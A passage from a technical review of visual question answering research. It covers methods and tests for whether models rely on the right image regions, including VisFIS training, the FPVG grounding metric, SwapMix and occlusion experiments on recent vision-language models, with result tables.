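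Masking box vectors avoids the problem of outlines, but a vector of −1s is easy to distinguish from a real box, because detector features of this kind are usually zero or positive. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a model has never received such a vector in training, its response depends partly on its random initial weights. VisFIS models do receive masked boxes in training, but they can therefore learn what a mask usually means.

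### Datasets and shifts

Ying and colleagues used CLEVR-XAI with exact masks, GQA with labels computed from the question, and VQA-HAT with human attention maps.

| Dataset | Training | Validation | ID test | OOD test | Relevance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 83,000 | 14,000 | 21,000 | 22,000 | 0.85 |
| GQA (reduced) | 101,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 |
| VQA-HAT | 36,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.55 |

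They grouped questions by their first few words, as VQA-CP does. VQA-CP puts each whole group in one split, but they put 80% of each group on one side and 20% on the other. The training, validation and ID test questions all came from the same side. The shift is therefore milder than in VQA-CP, and a model can't do well just by reversing the usual answers. They chose between versions of a model using the ID validation questions, so no choice depended on the OOD test.

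They set the thresholds by looking at examples and counting the questions left without a relevant box. On those questions, which made up 8% of the training data for GQA and 1% for the other two datasets, the model trained with the ordinary loss only. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS improved accuracy over a large part of the threshold range they tested, 0.1 to 0.98.

### Accuracy with the right regions and with random ones

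The table shows accuracy for UpDn with 95% confidence intervals. The VQA-HAT results cover only "other" questions. "Random masking" is a baseline that needs no annotations. The model is trained on the full images and on copies with random boxes masked, with the correct answer as the target for both. Hase and colleagues had proposed similar training for text classifiers. The last column shows VisFIS trained with random relevance labels.

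| Test | Ordinary training | Random masking | VisFIS | VisFIS, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, ID | 71.37 ± 0.57 | 71.72 ± 0.57 | 72.82 ± 0.56 | 69.70 ± 0.67 |
| CLEVR-XAI, OOD | 36.80 ± 1.00 | 39.08 ± 0.80 | 43.78 ± 1.11 | 33.28 ± 1.03 |
| GQA, ID | 51.82 ± 0.62 | 51.59 ± 0.65 | 54.81 ± 0.61 | 49.82 ± 0.62 |
| GQA, OOD | 31.80 ± 0.64 | 31.65 ± 0.82 | 34.88 ± 0.80 | 29.93 ± 0.89 |
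| VQA-HAT, ID | 37.53 ± 1.32 | 37.99 ± 1.35 | 38.75 ± 1.35 | 37.16 ± 1.30 |
| VQA-HAT, OOD | 28.76 ± 1.10 | 29.34 ± 1.03 | 31.21 ± 1.28 | 27.51 ± 1.17 |

VisFIS improved accuracy on every test, including the in-distribution tests, where HINT and SCR had lost accuracy in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments. A method that only weakened the language prior would probably not raise in-distribution accuracy. With random labels, VisFIS was less accurate than ordinary training on all six tests.

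Random masking accounts for 2.3 of the 7.0 points gained on the CLEVR-XAI OOD test, so the advantage over random masking, 4.7 points (± 1.4), is a fairer measure of what the labels contribute. On VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets with human attention maps, the advantage is 1.9 points. The two methods' intervals overlap, but both methods were evaluated on the same questions, and the researchers found the difference significant at the 5% level in a test that resampled questions and training runs.

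The size of the CLEVR-XAI gain also depends on the split. Ying and colleagues redrew the split three times, and OOD accuracy rose each time, from 50.4% to 52.8%, from 57.7% to 60.3% and from 58.8% to 62.1%. Each of these gains is less than half the gain in the main table, where the OOD test is much harder.

The stronger model LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text, benefited less. It improved from 73.8% to 74.8% on the CLEVR-XAI OOD test and dropped to 71.8% with random labels. Its best weights for the invariance and alignment losses were only 0.001 and 0.000001, so almost all of the gain probably comes from the two masking losses. The researchers did not test LXMERT on GQA or VQA-HAT because its pretraining data included questions from those sources.

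### Earlier methods on the same tests

The comparison includes HINT, SCR and GradMask (a 2019 method that penalises gradients outside the relevant regions). It also includes two methods from image classification that combine a gradient penalty with changes to the irrelevant regions. Chang and colleagues shuffle the pixels in those regions, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, add Gaussian noise. The figures are OOD accuracies for UpDn.

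| Method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.80 ± 1.00 | 31.80 ± 0.64 | 28.76 ± 1.10 |
| HINT | 37.96 ± 1.00 | 31.99 ± 0.77 | 27.38 ± 1.27 |
| SCR | 37.31 ± 0.86 | 31.61 ± 0.78 | 28.26 ± 1.15 |
| GradMask | 37.54 ± 0.71 | 31.99 ± 0.77 | 28.73 ± 1.44 |
| Chang and colleagues | 35.38 ± 0.92 | 30.40 ± 0.86 | 17.98 ± 1.75 |
| Singla and colleagues | 38.25 ± 1.39 | 32.58 ± 0.59 | 29.25 ± 2.12 |
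| VisFIS | 43.78 ± 1.11 | 34.88 ± 0.80 | 31.21 ± 1.28 |

HINT and SCR, which had added 8 or 9 points on VQA-CP v2, add almost nothing here. The milder shift is a more likely reason than the missing yes/no questions, because weakening the language prior helps less when the shift is mild. HINT and SCR also fail to improve on ordinary training when all question types are included, scoring 37.95% and 38.53% on the VQA-HAT OOD test, compared with 38.95%.

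The low scores for Chang and colleagues' method are little evidence against their idea of training on images without the main object, because Ying and colleagues left that part out and tested only the gradient penalty and the shuffling. They shuffled numbers in box vectors instead of pixels, which was by far the worst replacement in their own comparison.

Reich and Schultz later retested VisFIS on a larger GQA training set of 580,000 questions, using their word-vector descriptions of each box. With the detector's own output, OOD accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%. The size of the training set may partly explain the small gain, since Ying and colleagues found that relevance labels improved OOD accuracy most with 10,000 to 300,000 training questions. Once Reich and Schultz had corrected the descriptions and matched boxes by content, VisFIS raised accuracy from 45.4% to 48.7%. On questions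 for which the detector had found all the evidence, VisFIS raised it from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with about 64% for HINT and SCR.

### Which losses need the right regions

Ying and colleagues also gave random labels to one loss at a time and correct labels to the other three, for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI.

| Loss with random labels | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (VisFIS) | 72.82 | 43.78 |
| Sufficiency | 69.93 | 36.70 |
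| Uncertainty | 72.51 | 41.87 |
| Alignment | 71.27 | 39.58 |
| Invariance | 72.59 | 44.20 |
| All four | 69.70 | 33.28 |

The sufficiency loss causes most of the damage. Its random labels stay fixed throughout training, so if they hide the hydrant in one photograph, the model has to answer "red" without seeing it on every pass through the data. It can do this only by memorising the example or using a shortcut. The random-masking baseline draws new boxes each time, which is probably why it helps while fixed random labels hurt. The large gap between VisFIS and its random control overstates the value of correct labels, because part of the gap comes from the harm done by fixed random labels.

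The invariance loss works at least as well with random labels as with correct ones. Any contribution it makes to VisFIS apparently comes from restraining the gradients in general and does not depend on which boxes are irrelevant.

The row for the uncertainty loss is close to the control that Teney and colleagues' experiment lacked, because the target for masked images stays the same and only the choice of masked boxes changes. Using random boxes lowers OOD accuracy by 1.9 points and ID accuracy by 0.3. The choice of region therefore seems to have some effect, though the paper gives no intervals for these figures. The result may not hold for VQA-HAT, because it comes from computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and three other losses were active during training.

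### When masking becomes the signal

Ying and colleagues next used each loss on its own. Besides accuracy, they measured three of what they call "right for the right reason" scores. The first is accuracy when only the relevant boxes are visible, which is a keep test. The second is the average probability of the model's answer when only the irrelevant boxes are visible, a removal test in which lower is better. The third is how often the answer stays the same when some irrelevant boxes are added to the relevant ones. All figures are percentages for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI.

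| Training | ID | OOD | Accuracy, relevant only | Confidence, irrelevant only | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37 | 36.80 | 48.82 | 55.17 | 77.89 |
| Random masking | 71.73 | 39.08 | 73.59 | 60.93 | 92.59 |
| Sufficiency | 71.87 | 40.91 | 76.94 | 81.42 | 90.82 |
| Uncertainty | 71.30 | 38.34 | 10.75 | 4.16 | 86.58 |
| Invariance | 71.41 | 38.88 | 45.31 | 71.41 | 76.34 |
| Alignment | 72.04 | 41.61 | 61.19 | 64.22 | 79.51 |
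| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 72.33 | 41.54 | 77.83 | 41.68 | 89.70 |
| VisFIS (all four) | 72.82 | 43.78 | 76.65 | 43.64 | 91.72 |

VisFIS does better than ordinary training on all three scores. Accuracy with only the relevant boxes visible rises from 48.8% to 76.7%, and confidence with only irrelevant boxes visible falls from 55.2% to 43.6%.

When only irrelevant boxes are visible, the model trained with the uncertainty loss alone has low confidence, as intended, averaging 4%. But its accuracy with only the relevant boxes visible falls from 48.8% to 10.8%, while its accuracy on complete images hardly changes. Its confidence also drops by an average of 73 percentage points when only the boxes that matter most to its own answer are visible, compared with 35 points after ordinary training.

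The model probably learned to respond to the presence of any mask, whichever boxes it covers, though the researchers did not test this. In its training data, every complete image has a correct answer and every image with masked boxes has a uniform target. The presence of −1 vectors is enough to separate the two cases, so the model can fit both targets regardless of whether the hydrant is among the masked boxes. This explanation also fits the high rate of unchanged answers, since a model that responds to every mask in the same way will rarely change its answer when a few more boxes appear. Unfamiliar input cannot fully explain the result, because the ordinary model had never received masked boxes either and still answered 48.8% correctly.

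Training with the sufficiency loss alone has the opposite effect. Every masked image then has a correct answer, and the model's confidence when only irrelevant boxes are visible rises to 81%, compared with 55% after ordinary training. With both losses, the presence of a mask no longer predicts the target, so the model has to use what remains visible. Accuracy on relevant boxes is 77.8%, and confidence on irrelevant ones is 41.7%. This confidence is lower than after ordinary training but still far above that of a uniform distribution over answers, so even this model often commits to an answer without the evidence.

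Teney and colleagues' masked copies offer the same shortcut, but their models did not collapse on the focused test, perhaps because so few training questions had a masked copy. Singla and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with noise outside the main object overfitted to the noise and lost accuracy on clean photographs, so they left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. Together with a gradient penalty, this raised accuracy with a noisy background from 52.0% to 63.9% without lowering accuracy on clean images. Accuracy with noise on the object itself fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, which suggests that the networks relied more on the object rather than simply tolerating noise better.

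### Plausible explanations help only if they are faithful

Across the UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between accuracy and average agreement with the relevance labels was 0.14 ± 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. This does not support one rationale for training on human attention, that a model whose important regions match people's will answer more accurately. VisFIS has the highest OOD accuracy in the ablation but agrees less with the labels (a rank correlation of 0.23) than the ordinary model does (0.29).

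Ying and colleagues found that an explanation's agreement with the relevance labels was related to whether the answer was correct, once they separated about 4 million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the boxes that an explanation ranked highest and recording the change in confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed completely with the labels, and about 12.5% of the time when it disagreed completely. Among the least faithful, agreement made essentially no difference.

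This makes sense, because an unfaithful explanation reveals little about what the model used. The researchers add that the relationship may not be causal. Easy questions, for instance, could produce both correct answers and clear explanations. Chang and colleagues saw a similarly loose connection in image classifiers. On images with swapped backgrounds, the overlap between heat maps and the main object explained 40% of the variation in accuracy in one dataset and 8% in Waterbirds. A strong gradient penalty could also improve the overlap while lowering accuracy.

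### Masking scores and OOD accuracy

Scores from masking would be especially useful if they could predict how a model will perform on data it hasn't been tested on. To test this, Ying and colleagues trained 100 UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI with different losses and random seeds. They fitted a statistical model to 90 of them, used it to predict the OOD accuracy of the other 10 from measurements on ID data, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits.

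| Measurements on ID data | Correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with relevant boxes only | 0.333 |
| Rate of unchanged answers | 0.157 |
| Confidence with irrelevant boxes only | 0.021 |
| ID accuracy | 0.863 |
| ID accuracy and all three masking scores | 0.852 |
| ID accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the masking scores to ID accuracy made the predictions slightly worse. It also made them worse for UpDn on VQA-HAT (0.846 with the scores, 0.850 without) and for LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI (0.859 with, 0.898 without), but slightly better on GQA (0.875 with, 0.859 without). Ying and colleagues still consider the scores reasonable descriptions of how a model should behave, but do not recommend them as measures of OOD generalisation.

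The ablation suggests one reason for the failure. Training with random masks, which contain no information about relevance, raises accuracy with only the relevant boxes visible from 48.8% to 73.6%, close to the 76.9% reached by the sufficiency loss with correct labels. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a model is used to masked input. The mask also shows the model which objects matter, which may be why models trained on masked images score higher with only the relevant boxes than with the complete image.

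The OOD tests may also be at fault, since a model may be able to pass them, as with VQA-CP v2, without using the relevant regions. Reich and Schultz checked this in their paper on the role of visual grounding, using the combined test described earlier. It requires the answer to stay the same when the model sees only the relevant objects and to change when it sees only the irrelevant ones. On the full-size version of the GQA split, UpDn answered 44.6% of OOD questions correctly, but only 14.9% both correctly and with good grounding. LXMERT answered 53.5% correctly, and 17.3% both correctly and with good grounding. About two thirds of each model's correct answers therefore lacked good grounding, though some of these failures may reflect unfamiliar masked input, which the models had not been trained on.

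Reich and Schultz built a test that is much harder to pass without grounding. They took GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and kept the wording but changed the object's description in the model's input so that the correct answer became "dog" or "bird". UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% with the original descriptions to 16.3% with the altered ones, and most of its remaining correct answers were well grounded. Training on corrected object descriptions raised accuracy on the altered inputs to 64.4%, without an added grounding loss. None of the five models in this experiment was trained with VisFIS, so it is unclear whether the gains from its losses would carry over to such a test.

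## Testing trained models by removing or keeping relevant regions

The combined test that produced these figures for ungrounded correct answers is Reich and colleagues' FPVG ("faithful and plausible visual grounding"). It works on any trained model that receives an image as a set of objects, and it requires only the model's answers, not its gradients or attention weights.

### How FPVG works

The model answers each question three times: with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. If $\hat{a}_{\text{all}}$, $\hat{a}_{\text{rel}}$ and $\hat{a}_{\text{irrel}}$ are the three answers, the question counts as well grounded when

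$$\hat{a}_{\text{all}} = \hat{a}_{\text{rel}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{a}_{\text{all}} \neq \hat{a}_{\text{irrel}}$$

The model's score, FPVG₊, is the percentage of questions that meet both conditions.

Reich and colleagues take the relevant objects from GQA's labels. A detected box is relevant if its intersection over union with a labelled object is above 0.5, and irrelevant if it covers no more than a quarter of any labelled object. A box around the whole street meets neither condition, so it is left out of both reduced images, whereas a single threshold would force it into one of them. With their main detector, the average image has 91 boxes, of which 5 are relevant, 62 irrelevant and about 24 in neither set.

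A question can pass even if the model's first answer is wrong. A model may use the right object and still misidentify it, or answer "man" where the dataset has "person". Combining grounding with correctness gives four categories, which the table illustrates with six invented questions.

| Question | Correct answer | All objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
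| What colour is the hydrant? | red | red | red | yellow | Good grounding, correct |
| What is the man holding? | umbrella | stick | stick | phone | Good grounding, wrong |
| What colour is the bench? | brown | brown | brown | brown | Bad grounding, correct |
| What animal is on the grass? | dog | dog | cat | dog | Bad grounding, correct |
| What is next to the bench? | bin | bin | tree | car | Bad grounding, correct |
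| What colour is the car? | blue | white | white | white | Bad grounding, wrong |

This model answers four of the six questions correctly (67%) but has good grounding on only two (33%). It answers "brown" for the bench whatever it receives, as it would if it ignored the image. It apparently infers the dog from the surroundings, since it still answers correctly when the dog is removed but not when the rest of the scene is. It seems to need both relevant and irrelevant objects to answer the question about the bin.

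### Why both conditions must hold for the same question

In the table, four of the six answers survive the keep test and three change in the removal test. Those two rates would be compatible with one, two or three questions meeting both conditions, so they can't replace a check of each question. Average sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same weakness. Here are two invented models with identical averages:

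| | Question 1: sufficiency, comprehensiveness | Question 2: sufficiency, comprehensiveness | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.04 | 0.275, 0.32 |
| Model B | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.275, 0.32 |

Model A is well grounded on question 1. Model B is well grounded on neither question, because its confidence hardly changes on question 1 and drops sharply on question 2 regardless of which image regions are removed.

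When Reich and colleagues left out the second condition, UpDn's score on in-distribution questions from a reduced version of GQA rose from 17.5% to 77.6%. The difference implies that UpDn gave the same answer in all three runs on about 60% of questions. A model that never used the image would score 100% on this weaker test.

A comparison with the three importance rankings described earlier tested whether FPVG reflects what a model uses. When UpDn failed FPVG on a question, its attention ranked 26.6% of the relevant objects at the top, less than half the share when it passed. Ranking objects by leaving out one at a time also gave a lower share for failed questions (16.0%) than for passed ones, but the gradient-based heat map gave nearly the same share for both.

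### Scores across model families

The main comparison uses about 114,000 GQA validation questions. MAC, like UpDn, is built around attention, but applies it in several steps. MCAN and OSCAR+ are transformers, and OSCAR+ is also pretrained on a large amount of image and text data. MMN, DFOL and VLR first convert the question into a program. VLR, an earlier system by the same three researchers, then applies fixed rules to a scene graph. All figures are percentages.

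| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Good grounding (FPVG₊) | Correct with bad grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2 | 58.1 | 44.3 | 22.6 | 43.8 |
| UpDn | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| UpDn with HINT | 58.0 | 57.9 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 41.6 |
| MCAN | 65.8 | 67.3 | 44.6 | 26.4 | 45.6 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 | 49.6 |
| MMN | 68.2 | 64.4 | 43.9 | 28.2 | 46.3 |
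| DFOL | 57.5 | 57.4 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 32.6 | 39.6 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 32.8 |
| UpDn with OSCAR+'s detector | 64.8 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 33.2 | 40.9 |

Accuracy does not reliably predict grounding among these models. OSCAR+ is the most accurate, but VLR has the highest grounding score despite being one of the least accurate. Even with every relevant object removed, the models answer 36–50% of the questions correctly.

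HINT hardly improves UpDn's grounding, while VisFIS raises it by 7 points. Replacing the detector raises it by 8 points, but the new detector finds only 2 relevant boxes per image on average, so the test changes too. Reich and colleagues warn against comparing scores across detectors. When both models use the same detector, UpDn is better grounded than OSCAR+ (33.2% against 26.4%) but less accurate.

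### Grounding and OOD accuracy

Reich and colleagues then used the reduced GQA split that Ying and colleagues built to see whether grounding matters more when the usual answers change. The last four columns give the ratio of correct to wrong answers, separately for questions with good and bad grounding.

| Model | OOD accuracy | Good grounding, OOD | Good, ID | Good, OOD | Bad, ID | Bad, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
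| UpDn | 30.8% | 19.3% | 1.35 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| UpDn with HINT | 31.3% | 19.6% | 1.36 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 33.4% | 25.2% | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| MAC | 31.3% | 16.7% | 1.44 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| MMN | 36.5% | 17.9% | 1.91 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| VLR | 56.4% | 38.5% | 1.91 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

For UpDn, the ratio falls by 43% on well-grounded questions and by 61% on the others. The other trained models show the same pattern. The ratio hardly changes for VLR, whose rules don't depend on how common an answer is. Reich and colleagues conclude that poor grounding does more harm out of distribution, where a model can no longer rely on the usual answers.

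Part of this pattern follows from how FPVG sorts the questions. A model that answers from the language prior will tend to give the same answer when it is given only the irrelevant objects, so the question fails FPVG's test. Such answers are often right in distribution but mostly wrong on an OOD test built to change the usual answers. The result shows that answers that depend on the relevant objects hold up better, but not that training a model to use those objects would make it more accurate. MMN is more accurate than UpDn on the OOD test despite a slightly lower grounding score.

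Dropping the second condition reverses the pattern, as this explanation predicts. Answers based on priors then count as well grounded, and UpDn's ratio falls by 64% for "good" questions and 37% for the rest.

In their paper on the role of visual grounding, Reich and Schultz argue that in an ideal OOD test, a correct answer would require both good grounding and correct reasoning, so no answer should be correct with bad grounding, and accuracy couldn't exceed FPVG₊. The results for UpDn show that none of the four OOD tests they examined comes close to this ideal. For the two tests based on VQA questions, they used VQA-HAT's human attention maps to decide which objects were relevant.

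| OOD test | Accuracy | Good grounding | Correct with bad grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, split by Ying and colleagues | 44.6 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| GQA-OOD (questions with rare answers) | 43.7 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 36.2 |
| VQA-HAT, split by Ying and colleagues | 40.8 | 26.6 | 33.9 |

In the last column, an answer to a VQA question counts as correct if any of the ten annotators gave it, which is more lenient than the accuracy score. LXMERT, tested on the first three, reached 31.0–39.8% in that column. Some of these cases may come from faulty labels or unfamiliar input rather than shortcuts, but rates this high make OOD accuracy alone weak evidence of grounding.

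Their altered GQA questions come much closer to the ideal, with only 3–6% of answers correct despite bad grounding across five models. VLR answered 81.2% of the altered questions correctly, while UpDn and the three other trained models answered at most 21.1% correctly. Training on corrected object descriptions helped all four as much, or nearly as much, as it helped UpDn. Yet their accuracy on the original questions rose by less than 2 points, so testing only on those questions would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

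### How the definition of relevance changes the score

FPVG also depends on which boxes count as relevant. In *Uncovering the Full Potential*, Reich and Schultz computed it twice, first matching boxes to labels by location alone, then also requiring the right name and attributes. On OOD questions for which the detector had found all the evidence, UpDn scored 25.3% under the first definition and 12.9% under the second. Training with VisFIS and corrected data raised both scores, to 36.7% and 22.3%.

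On VQA-HAT, better grounding brought little or no gain in accuracy. VisFIS raised UpDn's FPVG₊ from 20.5% to 30.7% on the corresponding OOD questions, while accuracy went from 26.8% to 27.4%. With corrected training data, the grounding score rose from 21.4% to 33.5% and accuracy stayed at 28.6%. The results varied between training runs, by up to 10 points for one of the grounding scores, and the corrections could use only 80 object names and no attributes. Still, these results bear most directly on human attention, and they give little reason to expect that relying more on the attended regions will make a model more accurate.

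### Swapping irrelevant objects

FPVG's keep test removes all the irrelevant objects at once, while *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces them one at a time and leaves the relevant objects in place. In the paper's example, the question is about the colour of a woman's dress, so the tennis ball beside her shouldn't affect the answer. Replacing the ball's vector with a football's changed the model's answer from "orange" to "white".

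They replaced each irrelevant object in two ways: with a similar kind of object, such as a car in place of a bus, and with an object of the same kind but different attributes, such as a yellow bus in place of a red one. Each replacement was the vector of a real object from elsewhere in the dataset, so the model never received a blank or an artificial value. With $k$ swaps of each kind per object and $m$ irrelevant objects, every question had $2km$ altered versions.

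SwapMix changed more than 45% of MCAN's correct answers on GQA. An answer counts as changed if any swap changes it, so 45% isn't the chance that a single swap will do so. With $k = 10$ and 20 irrelevant objects, for example, there would be 400 swaps to try. LXMERT was much more robust, which Gupta and colleagues think may be due to its pretraining.

When they trained MCAN on the annotated objects and attributes instead of a detector's output, the rate fell from 45.0% to 16.4%. They infer that poor visual features make a model more likely to rely on irrelevant context. Overlapping boxes may also have contributed, because a detected box around the woman's racket could include part of her dress, and swapping that box would also alter some of the evidence.

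Gupta and colleagues also used the swaps in training, so the irrelevant objects changed with each pass through the data. This improved robustness by more than 40% and raised what they call effective accuracy by more than 5%.

### Occlusion tests of current models

FPVG and SwapMix alter object vectors, which current VLMs do not take as input, so recent tests change the pixels. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared which parts of an image people and nine models rely on. The models were released between 2017 and 2025, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Both people and models described the scene in a sentence rather than answering questions about it.

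The researchers used 100 COCO photographs and 100 film frames that show complicated social situations. A soft-edged black mask covered about a third of each image, in one of three positions. Twenty people described each masked image, and no one saw the same image with two different masks. The researchers then used the cosine similarity of text embeddings to compare each description with one of the unmasked image. They compared people's descriptions with the one that other people had voted the best, and each model's descriptions with its own. A large drop in similarity means that the hidden part of the image mattered to the description.

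Each image gives three similarities for people and three for the model. The researchers recorded a *spatial dependence error* when the correlation between the two sets was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people. The recent models made almost none of the study's other errors, such as missing, misidentifying or inventing objects, but they still made some spatial dependence errors. Over the years, these errors became less common on the film frames but stayed about as common on the COCO photographs.

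However, a correlation over three values can be very unstable. Suppose the similarities for people are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.80. A model with similarities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.91 correlates with them at 0.72, while one with 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89 correlates at −0.72. Neither model's description changes much under any mask, yet the second could count as relying on different regions from people.

Spatial dependence errors also had the weakest association with poor descriptions. Average similarity to the best human description was 0.71 with no errors, 0.56 with a spatial dependence error, and about 0.4 with a missed, misidentified or invented object. A model may describe a scene well from different regions because the same situation is often visible in several places, but the answer to a question about one small object may be visible in only one.

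*Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on 524 such questions after masking either the evidence or a control region of equal area. V\* consists of questions about small details, and TreeBench also tests fine-grained perception.

| Questions | Number | Evidence masked | Control masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 37.0% | 59.2% | 22.1 points |
| V\* | 191 | 43.5% | 82.2% | 38.7 points |
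| TreeBench | 333 | 33.3% | 45.9% | 12.6 points |
| Evidence under 0.21% of the image | 174 | 42.5% | 70.1% | 27.6 points |
| Evidence over 2.4% of the image | 175 | 31.4% | 45.1% | 13.7 points |

The control mask lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with the original images, so almost all of the drop comes from losing the marked regions. The model also reasoned for longer without them, averaging 9,251 tokens instead of 5,784. This is good evidence that a small current model uses the marked regions for many of these questions. Some of the remaining 37.0% will be lucky guesses, since the benchmarks are multiple-choice.

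### Changing the decisive evidence

When masking removes the evidence for an answer, it is unclear what a model should answer. If an experimenter changes the evidence instead, the new image has its own correct answer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, built 687 pairs of images this way. The two images in a pair share a question but have different correct answers because of a small change to the number of objects, an attribute, a position or a rule. For example, the label on a weight might change from 8 kg to 4 kg.

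A program generated 515 of the pairs from 13 hand-written templates. The other 172 are edited images from MathVision, a collection of visual mathematics problems. The results therefore concern diagrams and puzzles more than everyday photographs.

The researchers queried the two images separately and reported two measures. *Pair accuracy* is the percentage of pairs with both answers correct. Among pairs with at least one correct answer, the *collapse rate* is the percentage where the model gives the same answer for both images. They tested 24 models in May 2026, and the table shows eleven of them. The last column is calculated from the published rates and covers only pairs with exactly one correct answer.

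| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Repeated answer when one of two is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.5% | 47.7% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 27.6% | 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 18.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.1% | 53% |
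| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% | 54% |

The strongest models solve about 80% of the pairs and have collapse rates below 8%, so their answers follow the evidence on most of these problems. The collapse rate is low partly because it is calculated over all pairs, including those with two correct answers, which can't collapse. When these models get exactly one image right, they repeat that answer for the other image about half the time.

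A repeated answer does not always mean that the model ignored the change. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that gets exactly one image right must have given the same answer twice. Truncation can also make the collapse rate too low, because a response cut off before the answer never counts as a repeat.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues tested five models on edits of the same size in regions that don't affect the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer for 96% of the decisive edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 81% and 40%, so unstable answers, rather than sensitivity to the evidence, probably explain many of its changes. The other three models changed their answers for 76–77% of the decisive edits and 18–25% of the irrelevant ones.

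Repeats were most common when the edit was smallest. In templates where the researchers could vary how many decisive elements they changed, the collapse rate fell as they changed more. This suggests that some models failed to detect small differences, which is a problem of perception rather than reliance on a shortcut.

A model's previous answer can also interfere with the test. In a second experiment, the models received the original image and then the edited one in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus now kept its first answer in 39.2% of the relevant pairs, and its pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o's pair accuracy rose from 23.3% to 31.0%. Anyone who runs a masking test in a single conversation could therefore mistake a model's tendency to repeat its earlier answer for poor grounding.

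### What a failed test can mean

Suppose a model still answers "red" after the experimenter masks the hydrant. The model may be using the language prior, which the experimenter can check by running it without the image. If it no longer answers "red", something in the masked image must have supported the answer. Lan and colleagues made this comparison for questions about whether an object is present. With the object blacked out, models still leaned clearly towards "yes", more than they did with no image, so the prior alone can't explain that tendency.

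The rest of the scene may support the answer instead, either through a spurious region such as the fire engine or through real evidence such as the hydrant's reflection in a shop window. A model that uses the reflection fails the removal test even though its reasoning is sound. Replacing the hydrant with a yellow one and leaving the reflection red would not distinguish these cases either, because the edited image would contradict itself. The experimenter has to mask the suspected sources one at a time, as SwapMix does with its swaps.

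Incomplete annotation, like the unmarked second hydrant, can produce the same result. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about a footballer's shirt, where only one player is labelled but the teammates wear the same colour. FPVG then counts a sensible answer as badly grounded.

Masking the regions that the model itself attends to avoids this dependence on annotators. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) did this in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* with a model built on Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy on V\* fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, but only to 77.7% when they masked the same number of random regions. The regions clearly mattered to the model, but this test can't show whether they were the right ones, because a model that relied on the fire engine would give a similar result.

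The input may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. This is most likely to matter in the keep test, which removes most of the image. FPVG cuts UpDn's input from 91 boxes to 5 on average, but UpDn's accuracy stays at about 58%, so the model generally still works on the reduced input. However, nearly a quarter of its answers on the reduced GQA split changed in the keep test, and unfamiliar input could account for some of these changes.

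*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) warns of such failures when masking destroys too much of the image, so it masks only the patches that most influence the response. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), which tests medical models, compares masks over the evidence with random masks of the same area. For whole images, it also averages over blank, grey, noisy, blurred, shuffled and swapped versions, so the result does not depend on one kind of replacement.

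Reich and colleagues report no random control for FPVG. Its removal condition removes about 29 of the 91 boxes, counting those in neither set, and removing 29 random boxes would presumably change some answers too. Some questions may therefore pass because the model's answers are unstable. Without that control, FPVG₊ is more useful for comparing models with the same detector than for estimating how many answers are truly grounded.

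## Masking automatically located evidence in reinforcement learning

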